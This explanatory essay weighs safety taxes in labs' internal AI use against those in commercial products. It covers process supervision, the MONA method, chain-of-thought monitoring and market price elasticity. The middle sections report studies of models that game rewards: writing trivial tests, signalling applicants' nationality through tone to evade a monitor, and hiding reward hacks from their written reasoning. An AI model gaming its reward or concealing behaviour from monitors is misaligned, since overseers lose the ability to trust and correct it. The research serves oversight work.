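# Safety taxes in internal research deployments and in commercial products

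## What is a safety tax, and what counts as internal deployment?

A safety tax is any performance, money, staff time or speed of development that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe or keep it safe. Many researchers call this an "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The size of the tax matters because developers tend to drop safety measures that are too burdensome, and the burden they will accept may depend on who uses the system.

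Suppose a lab has a model that writes and runs code, and adds a check in which a second model reads every step and an engineer looks at any that seem odd. A job that used to cost $10 now costs $20 and finishes an hour later. If the lab sells the model, it must charge the extra $10 or absorb it, and customers who dislike the price or the wait can go to a rival that skips the check. If the lab's own researchers use the model with the same check at the same cost, there are no customers to lose, but the researchers wait an hour longer and the lab runs fewer experiments on the same budget. For a lab racing a rival to the next model, that may be the larger loss. The question here is whether a lab can bear it more easily than losing customers.

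### Three kinds of tax

The usual terms for safety taxes come from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote while he led alignment work at OpenAI. He sorts the taxes by what the developer gives up.

Leike defines a performance tax by comparing a safer model with the pretrained model it was built from, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be helpful or safe. If the safer model does worse on some capability, there is a performance tax on that capability. His example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the later training. The definition applies to each capability separately, so a model can have a tax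 on translation and none on arithmetic.

A development tax is what a lab spends on researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers in order to make a system safe. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that spending depended little on the model's size. A model ten times as expensive would have needed about the same effort, so the tax would have been about a tenth as large as a percentage of the model's development cost. But he expects labs to put larger teams on larger models.

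A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one safe enough to use. For GPT-3, this delay was about nine months, because OpenAI had to collect example answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers and train on those in sequence, debugging at each step. By the time Leike wrote, reusing data and code had cut the delay to about three months. He did not expect it to stay this short, because more capable models would do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the old techniques would then stop working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while staff hardened the research environments and extended their monitoring.

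### Putting a price on lost performance

It isn't obvious how large a tax a two-point loss on a translation test represents. Leike therefore proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra inference compute needed to undo the loss. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it. If the safer model needs T% more inference compute to raise its performance from Z′ back to Z, the tax on that capability is T%.

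A common way to improve performance with more computing is to generate several answers to the same task and keep the best. Suppose the safer model matches the old one only if it generates two answers per task. Over 100 tasks, the old model generates 100 answers and the safer model generates 200, so the tax is 100%.

Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers, but only on 10% of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but the tax is 30% if the first answer is kept as one of the four. Out of 100 tasks, ninety take one answer each and ten take four each, which makes 130 answers where the old model produced 100. The tax is 40% only if each of the ten hard tasks takes five answers, one that the lab throws away and then four fresh ones. A lab might work like that if, for instance, it finds out that a task is hard only by seeing a first answer too poor to keep. The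 100% in the simpler case also counts the first answer, since throwing it away would have made the tax 200%. In general, drawing n answers on a share f of the tasks produces a tax of f × (n − 1) if the first answer counts as one of the n, and f × n if it does not.

T leaves out the computing needed to pick the best answer. T also works only if more computing can restore what the safety work took away. If training has taught a model to refuse a legitimate request, a hundred attempts may bring a hundred refusals, and no value of T describes the loss. The hours an engineer spends reading a finished model's work recur with every job, as inference does, but they appear neither in T nor in a development budget that closes when the model is ready. They still belong in the safety tax, and in research they may be the most expensive part of it.

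### Taxes below zero

Some safety measures make a system more useful, so their tax is negative. InstructGPT is again the standard example. A pretrained model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of helping the user, and the training that made InstructGPT safer also made it more helpful. Leike reports that in OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included a few worked examples. The same training had a positive tax on translation and a heavily negative one on general usefulness. However, the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can push the tax back up.

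Whether a safety measure counts as a tax or a saving can also depend on the baseline. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews most actions before the assistant takes them. According to The Daily AI Digest's newsletter *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), customers paid for that review in extra tokens, the units of text by which AI labs bill, until Anthropic dropped the charge in August 2026. The classifier is a tax compared with no review, but it saves the user a good deal of time compared with the older practice of asking them to approve every action.

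### What counts as internal

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from external deployment, where customers or the public get access, and from development, where the system exists but does no work yet. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had already given almost the same definition. The word "exclusively" suits writing on regulation, where the hard case is a model that no outsider has used, but it suits a question about costs less well. A lab's staff may work with models the lab also sells, and the lab then bears the cost of checking that work just as it does with an unreleased model. Here, internal deployment therefore means a lab's use of its own models for its own work, whether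 or not it has released them.

Unreleased models are still an important part of internal deployment. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

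Internal deployment is harder to distinguish from development. A model still in training is under development, but if engineers ask it to repair the code that runs the training, they have deployed it. OpenAI's two-week pause counts as a pause in development, although the company's researchers felt it in their daily work.

Internal and external versions of a model also often have different safeguards. Kwon and Casper observe that labs often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because the users are employees and the unrestricted model is more useful to them. Labs also give internal systems permissions that customers' chatbots don't get, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. In this setting, checking what an agent does to the lab's own machines matters much more than filtering harmful requests from strangers. The practice of removing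 filters is also some weak evidence that labs still care about safety taxes when the users aren't customers.

### Three uses inside a lab

Labs use their models internally for three purposes, and the case for accepting a safety tax differs among them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has an example of each.

Automated alignment research is research on making AI systems safer that is done mostly by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week.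 The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Leike has argued that this kind of research can tolerate a performance tax that would make a product uncompetitive, because the research does not have to compete in a market.

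Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable. Anthropic regularly tests one part of this work by giving a model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, but its researchers go through the same loop of rewriting, running and timing code.

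Ordinary engineering keeps the lab and its products running. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

The three differ in purpose, but their purposes overlap. Faster training code also helps an alignment team run its experiments, and OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Published figures on agent use seldom separate the three. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and alignment and capability projects go through the same phases. Anthropic does report how it divides computing between AI development and safety research. According to a report on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*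 (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research's share of computing does not measure the whole safety effort, because such research usually needs far less computing than training a frontier model.

### What the agents do in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks without help when the task would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI published these figures on 18 November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that researchers had changed what they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the rise. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person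 supervised. IT之家 reports that, on the same scale, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured and fully autonomous in none of it. Claude itself did much of the rating behind these Anthropic figures.

People still choose the research direction. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. The agents mostly write code, watch training runs, give technical help and analyse experiments.

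The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices customers pay. At those prices, a performance tax of 30% would add $720 a day for that researcher, and a tax of 100% would add $2,400. The lab presumably pays less than list price for its own computing, but the extra work would use up some of its research compute, the computing it spends on developing and studying models rather than serving customers. That would leave less for experiments.

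Human attention is even scarcer. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). Running time is a poor measure of how much of that activity needs review, but nobody can read all of it. A lab's supervision-time budget compares the human hours available for checking AI work with the hours that checking needs. Anthropic already calls human code review a new bottleneck.

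### Judging the steps or the result

The time a check takes depends heavily on what the checker looks at. Outcome supervision means judging and rewarding only the final result, as when an electrical inspector visits a finished house and tries the switches. Process supervision means judging and rewarding the steps that led to the result. An inspector working this way follows the cables while the walls are still open, which takes more visits and holds up the plasterers.

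An AI agent's steps are its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Checking these steps costs more than checking only the result, because a developer has to pay for computing if another model reads them or for salaries if people do. But it can reveal problems that the result doesn't show, just as inspecting a house's wiring can reveal that it will overheat within the year even though the lights come on.

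## What does it cost to supervise how an AI works, not only what it delivers?

The cost of process supervision is easiest to measure in mathematics. A person can judge a written solution line by line, and a program can check the final answer at almost no cost, so the extra expense of judging the steps is clear. In other kinds of work the costs are harder to see, and some appear only when a developer uses judgements of the steps to train a model.

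### From labelled steps to a reward model

The developer first needs some reasoning to judge. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model built on OpenAI's GPT-4 write solutions to hard mathematics problems, one step to a line. Human labellers read each solution from the top and marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. For most of the project, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. Labellers could see the right final answer, but the researchers gave them no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

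Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's work. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a complete solution x and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates a probability for every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this probability as p_t = PRM([q, x_1:t−1], x_t), where x_t is the current step and x_1:t−1 are the steps before it.

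Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the solution by the estimated probability that every step is right. If the reward model gives the steps of a four-step solution 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.83. If the last step got 0.30 instead, the solution would score about 0.28, and the 0.30 would also show where it went wrong.

A developer can use such scores to pick the best of many solutions, which leaves the model unchanged. It can also train the model with the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write steps that score well, whether or not the steps are correct.

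Most of the money goes on labelling the AI's steps. Lightman and colleagues could grade final answers automatically but found no simple way to do the same for steps. They collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality checks and steps that a labeller could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. If each label took ten seconds, at a guess, the full set would have taken about 3,000 hours. Labellers also had to pass a 30-problem screening test by agreeing with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time.

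The researchers saved some of this labour by mostly showing labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model had rated highly, since labelling obvious mistakes does little to improve the model. In a simulation with AI labels, picking solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels as a similar selection method to get the same result.

All of this is a development tax, and it rises with the difficulty of the work. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used only one set of school problems because of the up-front cost of recruiting annotators with the right expertise. A lab would need AI researchers to label the steps of an AI research project, and their time is already scarce.

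### The case for judging steps

One reason to supervise how an AI works is that many tasks have no known correct answer to check its output against. A developer training an AI to forecast the effects of a policy over thirty years cannot wait thirty years for each training signal. The developer can still check whether the forecast uses sound data and draws reasonable inferences, much as engineers trust a new bridge before any traffic has crossed it because they have checked the design. Research into the safety of future AI systems is also hard to check against outcomes, because those systems do not exist yet.

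The other reason is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. A developer's measure of the final result only approximates what the developer wants, and training pushes a model towards anything that raises the measure. If gaming the measure is easier than doing the job, a capable enough model will probably learn to game it. Rewarding individual steps gives no credit for a high score reached by a bad method, if the overseer can recognise that the method is bad.

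In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts how much an overseer can recognise. He discusses an influential version of process supervision from Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, who wanted to build AI systems from task breakdowns that people can understand and to supervise the reasoning steps directly. In his example, an AI working on cheaper laser sensors for cars prints out each step of its plan, and people grade the printouts. But each printout is the outcome of computation that nobody has inspected. On this view, the graders still supervise outcomes, only smaller and more frequent ones, and people who call this process supervision are hoping that nothing important happens between the printouts.

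### A negative tax in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of supervising a model's final answers with supervising its steps. They used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained some versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model only on whether the final answer was right, and others on the steps, either by imitating the worked solutions that come with the problems or by using a process reward model. To train that reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. This produced 9,856 step labels, roughly a hundredth of the number OpenAI later collected.

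Training on worked solutions rather than outcomes made little difference to final answers. The model trained on outcomes got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the model trained on worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. When an outcome reward model helped choose among 96 attempts, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The reasoning differed more. Uesato and colleagues had people look for wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. The best of the models whose training relied directly on final answers had at least one wrong step in 12.4% of these solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with process rewards. These figures are rough because they rest on 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

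Better reasoning steps help a teacher, or a scientist who plans to build on the argument, but not a customer who wants only the final answer. The expense of supervising those steps can therefore be worthwhile in one use and wasted in another, even though the final answers are equally accurate in both.

The DeepMind team also found a way to reduce flawed reasoning without step labels. They trained outcome reward models only on labels for final answers, but the models' predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with those outcome labels. Reinforcement learning against such a model reduced flawed reasoning to 5.5%. This may work because a false step in short arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, so a model must detect false steps to predict wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

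Lightman and colleagues studied the same question with far more labels and a much harder set of problems, MATH. Their process reward model chose among up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It outperformed the outcome reward model at every number of attempts, and the gap widened as the number grew. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent for the model to have seen, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

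The researchers had trained the two reward models on different sets of solutions, so they also ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of supervision varied. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to supply the labels instead. Process supervision gave better results with every amount of data. They concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, and said that nobody knew how far the result would apply in other fields.

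Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, distinguishes between kinds of tax in a way that helps make the claim more precise. The performance tax was negative because the system needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, but the development tax was positive because step labels took over a million human judgements, while answer-checking took none. Whether the total tax was negative depends on what else OpenAI could have bought with the money. The smaller comparison can't settle this because a model produced its step labels at modest cost.

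The result is also limited because Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among solutions. They never trained the solution-writing model on the reward model's scores, so the solution-writing model could not learn which incorrect steps score well.

### Why developers went back to outcomes

Developers of reasoning models want to train on the scores of learned reward models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has documented what happened when it tried. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek's work, explains that the company trained the first version using only rewards that a program can compute by matching answers, running code and checking the format. DeepSeek added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety near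 the end of training, once the model could reason well.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the choices behind published research, gives the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and a lab that uses one has to keep retraining it.

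DeepSeek could train its model without grading individual steps because it had a free and reliable check on the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the company had the model attempt each problem several times and rewarded each attempt relative to the others. If four of sixteen attempts succeed, training makes whatever those four did more likely, and nobody has to identify which step helped. The guide adds that process rewards become unnecessary because the task is checkable, but that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective work. AI research includes both checkable and subjective work. A lab can time a training script precisely, but it has no comparable test for whether a research direction was worth taking.

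DeepSeek accepted a small performance tax to make its model's reasoning readable. The first version of its model mixed languages in its chain of thought and was hard to follow, so the team added a reward for keeping to one language. They kept the reward despite the drop in performance because people preferred the result.

Later work on process rewards reports similar limits. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), process reward models speed up learning by identifying the faulty step, but a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors. Researchers have nonetheless applied the method to science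 and medicine, including laboratory protocols in biology (*BioPRM*, 2026).

Much recent work tries to avoid human labels, which *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls expensive and hard to scale. Its method trains a model to judge whether a solution is correct and bases the reward only on that verdict. To reach correct verdicts, the model has to get better at finding false steps in its own reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that tests each step against a declared specification. This needs no labels and is harder to game, but it works only where someone can write the specification.

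A third approach estimates the value of a step by having a model finish the task many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that process rewards for agents have to rely on eventual outcomes in some way like this, because it is rarely clear whether a single action was correct. The labels are cheap to produce, but they lose much of the safety benefit of supervising steps, because a step that sets up a trick gets a good label if the trick works.

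### Approving a step before seeing its results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Google DeepMind that does not allow labels of that kind. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task, before seeing what comes of it, and later results do not affect how the agent learns to take that step.

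Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. An agent trained with MONA maximises only

r_i + a_i

where a_i is the overseer's approval of step i. The agent can still carry out long plans, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's approval. It has no incentive to take a step whose only merit is a payoff that the overseer did not foresee.

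Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a two-step programming task. A Gemini model first wrote tests for a program and earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a second reward for passing its own tests. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 0.9, while the program passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.9 when training the first step, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests.

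The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The performance tax was therefore negative by the measure that mattered, although it was positive by the developer's own measure. Both methods received the same feedback, so MONA needed no extra labels.

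In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion, and it scored higher than any model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without that information. Its lower score is a performance tax, but an honest lender would not want the points gained by using nationality.

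The third experiment used a simple grid world where an agent is meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead pushed a block in front of the camera to keep the game going and scored twice. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead those rewards could be. A longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the trick more likely, so a developer can adjust the horizon to choose how large a safety tax to accept.

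MONA's larger drawback, which doesn't show up in such small tasks, is that it can penalize good actions that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rated it poorly. A lab that trained research agents this way would lose the ideas that look wrong to its staff but turn out to be right, and those can be the most valuable ones.

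Better overseers would lose fewer of these ideas but would take more resources. The paper suggests that a developer could base its approval on a prediction market or on the work of a whole research team. The developer could not base approval on trial runs, because when the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a frozen copy of a model make the decision, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as writing a program that only lists the answers needed to pass its tests.

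Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking. They recommended more monitoring first. That advice depends on how much of an agent's work people can follow, and by late 2026 agents were finishing research tasks that would take a person several hours.

### When rewards spoil the reasoning

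Process supervision rewards a model's reasoning, which can make its chain of thought a worse guide to what the model is doing. Monitoring relies heavily on the chain of thought, so this is a drawback even though it doesn't appear in any budget. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* described training a model to write reasoning that people endorse as an alignment benefit. But a model can also learn to write such reasoning while doing something else.

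*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google gives the details in a longer document, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the key passage. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model gave no hint of in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

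Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks, and the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by about a tenth, from 888 to about 801. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the model was cheating more.

The run was small and did not produce a released model. But in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

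Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that differed from the stated task, then had another model read their reasoning for signs of hacking. The best detection score was 0.34. This score is usually the share of hacks caught multiplied by the share of honest answers cleared, so a coin toss would give 0.25. Some models reasoned as if they were following the instructions and hacked in the final output, while others cut their reasoning to short, uninformative phrases. On programming tasks, the monitor did well only when a model still drafted its solution in its reasoning.

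In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and still conveyed it through its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before this training. So a penalty on reasoning is one of several causes of concealment, and a lab that avoids such penalties still has to get its other rewards right.

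The cost of supervising an agent's steps depends a good deal on whether the developer trains on them or only monitors them. Having a second model read the agent's reasoning adds an expense to every job, but it does not teach the agent to hide anything as long as the monitor's alerts stay out of the agent's training. Keeping them out means that when the lab finds a model planning a shortcut, it must forgo the easiest response, which is to penalise the plan, and spend staff time repairing the task or the reward. Even indirect use of the alerts could do damage. If engineers run several versions of a training job and keep the one that triggers the fewest alerts, they may be selecting the version that conceals the most.

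There is some evidence that monitoring a model's reasoning still works. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models were poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to mislead a reader. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with more of this control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. A lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning has to keep paying for tests of whether that reasoning is still informative.

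### The comparison with managing people

Estimates of the whole tax range widely. Byrnes thinks it would be very big, and potentially infinite, for the AI systems that worry him most. If it were infinite, an AI trained this way could not do anything significant. These are future systems that learn through planning and reward, roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he allows that his view may not apply to language models.

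A more hopeful view is that organisations might accept a large loss of output to keep track of how AI works, since they already accept one to keep track of their staff. Supervisors who insist on understanding everything slow the work down badly unless they are as quick as the people they supervise, and they would get more done if they judged only by results. Yet organisations make talented people write proposals, explain their reasoning and wait for approval, and probably lose a large part of what those people could produce. They accept the loss because they think the alternative is worse.

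Byrnes replies that comparing process supervision to managing an employee misunderstands it. In the version he examines, which he learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky, the AI thinks with no internet access and nobody to talk to, then proposes a single action, such as sending an email. Every so often, the developer stops the process and has an auditor rate the proposal before anyone acts on it. The rating changes only how the AI thinks between actions, and the developer never trains the AI on anything that happens after the email is sent. The AI may brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human can follow, as long as the auditor approves of the proposal at the end.

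No manager works like that. A manager may never look at an employee's notes, but both of them find out whether the product sold and do things differently the next time. The nearest human equivalent may be an examiner who gives marks for the working in a mathematics paper, which is a fair description of Lightman's labellers but not of how most jobs are supervised.

The two sides are partly estimating different things. Reading and understanding an AI's work takes skilled people's time, and managers' experience is a reasonable guide to how much of that organisations will tolerate. Keeping results out of training means the AI can't learn from them. No workplace has operated that way, and measurements of this loss so far come from toy problems such as the loan applications and the blocked camera.

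## How large a safety tax can a commercial product bear?

Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market. The argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* needs three premises:

1. Several companies sell models of about equal capability.
2. Customers can move from one company to another cheaply.
3. Customers notice lost capability, or a higher price, more readily than they notice extra safety.

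If all of these hold, a company that bears a safety tax while its rivals don't will lose customers to them, even if the tax is small. Leike states that models are similar and switching is easy, but leaves implicit that customers don't notice the extra safety. The argument depends on this premise because customers who could see the extra safety might think it worth paying for.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors were more widely adopted. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. A company with no rivals would feel some of the same pressure to keep the safety tax low, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and every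 day of delay loses sales.

### Similar models, slow-moving customers

Models overtake each other quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of AI models through Microsoft Azure and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. None of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

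Customers are slower to leave than we would expect from Leike's argument. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but by December 2025 they still accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic. If a 10% difference in price were enough to move most customers, an 87% difference should have moved nearly all of them. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and thinner support.

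Firms also tend to settle on one model. On Azure, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their traffic to one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes some of this loyalty to chat histories and personal settings, which don't transfer easily between providers. But it also notes that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which suggests that a low enough price can overcome this loyalty.

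The premise about what customers notice looks stronger. Most public data on AI model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A firm can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but it would need hundreds of runs, and someone to read them, to learn how often the model cuts corners when unobserved.

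### What a 10% price rise would cost

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, a 10% price rise multiplies usage by 1.1^(−ε) and revenue by 1.1^(1−ε), so revenue falls if ε is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

Demirer and colleagues estimate price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, using only open-weight models, which several hosting companies offer at different prices. The estimates measure how much traffic a host loses when it charges more than other hosts of the same model, not how price affects demand for one lab's model or for AI as a whole. A simpler comparison across all these models gave 0.55, which is too low because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day removes that problem. The 1.11 is still imprecise, with a standard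 error of 0.22, and some of the measured sensitivity may come from OpenRouter's software, which often picks the host for the customer and takes price into account.

Demirer and colleagues say only that elasticities for the whole market are "substantially smaller". If one host raises its price, customers can switch to another, but if every seller does, they can only use less AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, but that figure comes from comparing different models, so it probably has the same downward bias as the 0.55.

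Estimates that track the market over time can instead overstate how strongly usage responds to price. In EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), the elasticity for the whole platform drops from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. Taken literally, an elasticity of 5.5 means that a 10% price rise would cut usage by 41%. But usage also grew because models improved and people found more uses for them, and a comparison over time counts that growth as a response to price. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reads the same data as showing that the elasticity is heading towards zero, and cautions that OpenRouter is only a slice of the market, dominated by developers who want the newest models.

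OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the nearest thing to an experiment on a single lab's models, a half-price offer on two of OpenAI's cheaper models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI cut its own list prices three days into the offer, so for most of the period Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of Sol, a more expensive OpenAI model still at full price, rose by about 10%. The implied elasticity is about 1.9 for Terra (ln 5.6 / ln 2.5) and about 1.1 for Luna (ln 13.8 / ln 10).

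The table applies these estimates to a 10% price rise. The figure for the whole market is an assumption, chosen to be well below the estimate for hosts.

| Who raises the price | Elasticity | Usage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host of an open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | −10% | −1% |
| One lab, on a model like Terra (OpenRouter) | 1.9 | −17% | −8% |
| One lab, on a model like Luna (OpenRouter) | 1.1 | −10% | −1% |
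| Every seller at once (assumed) | 0.5 | −5% | +5% |

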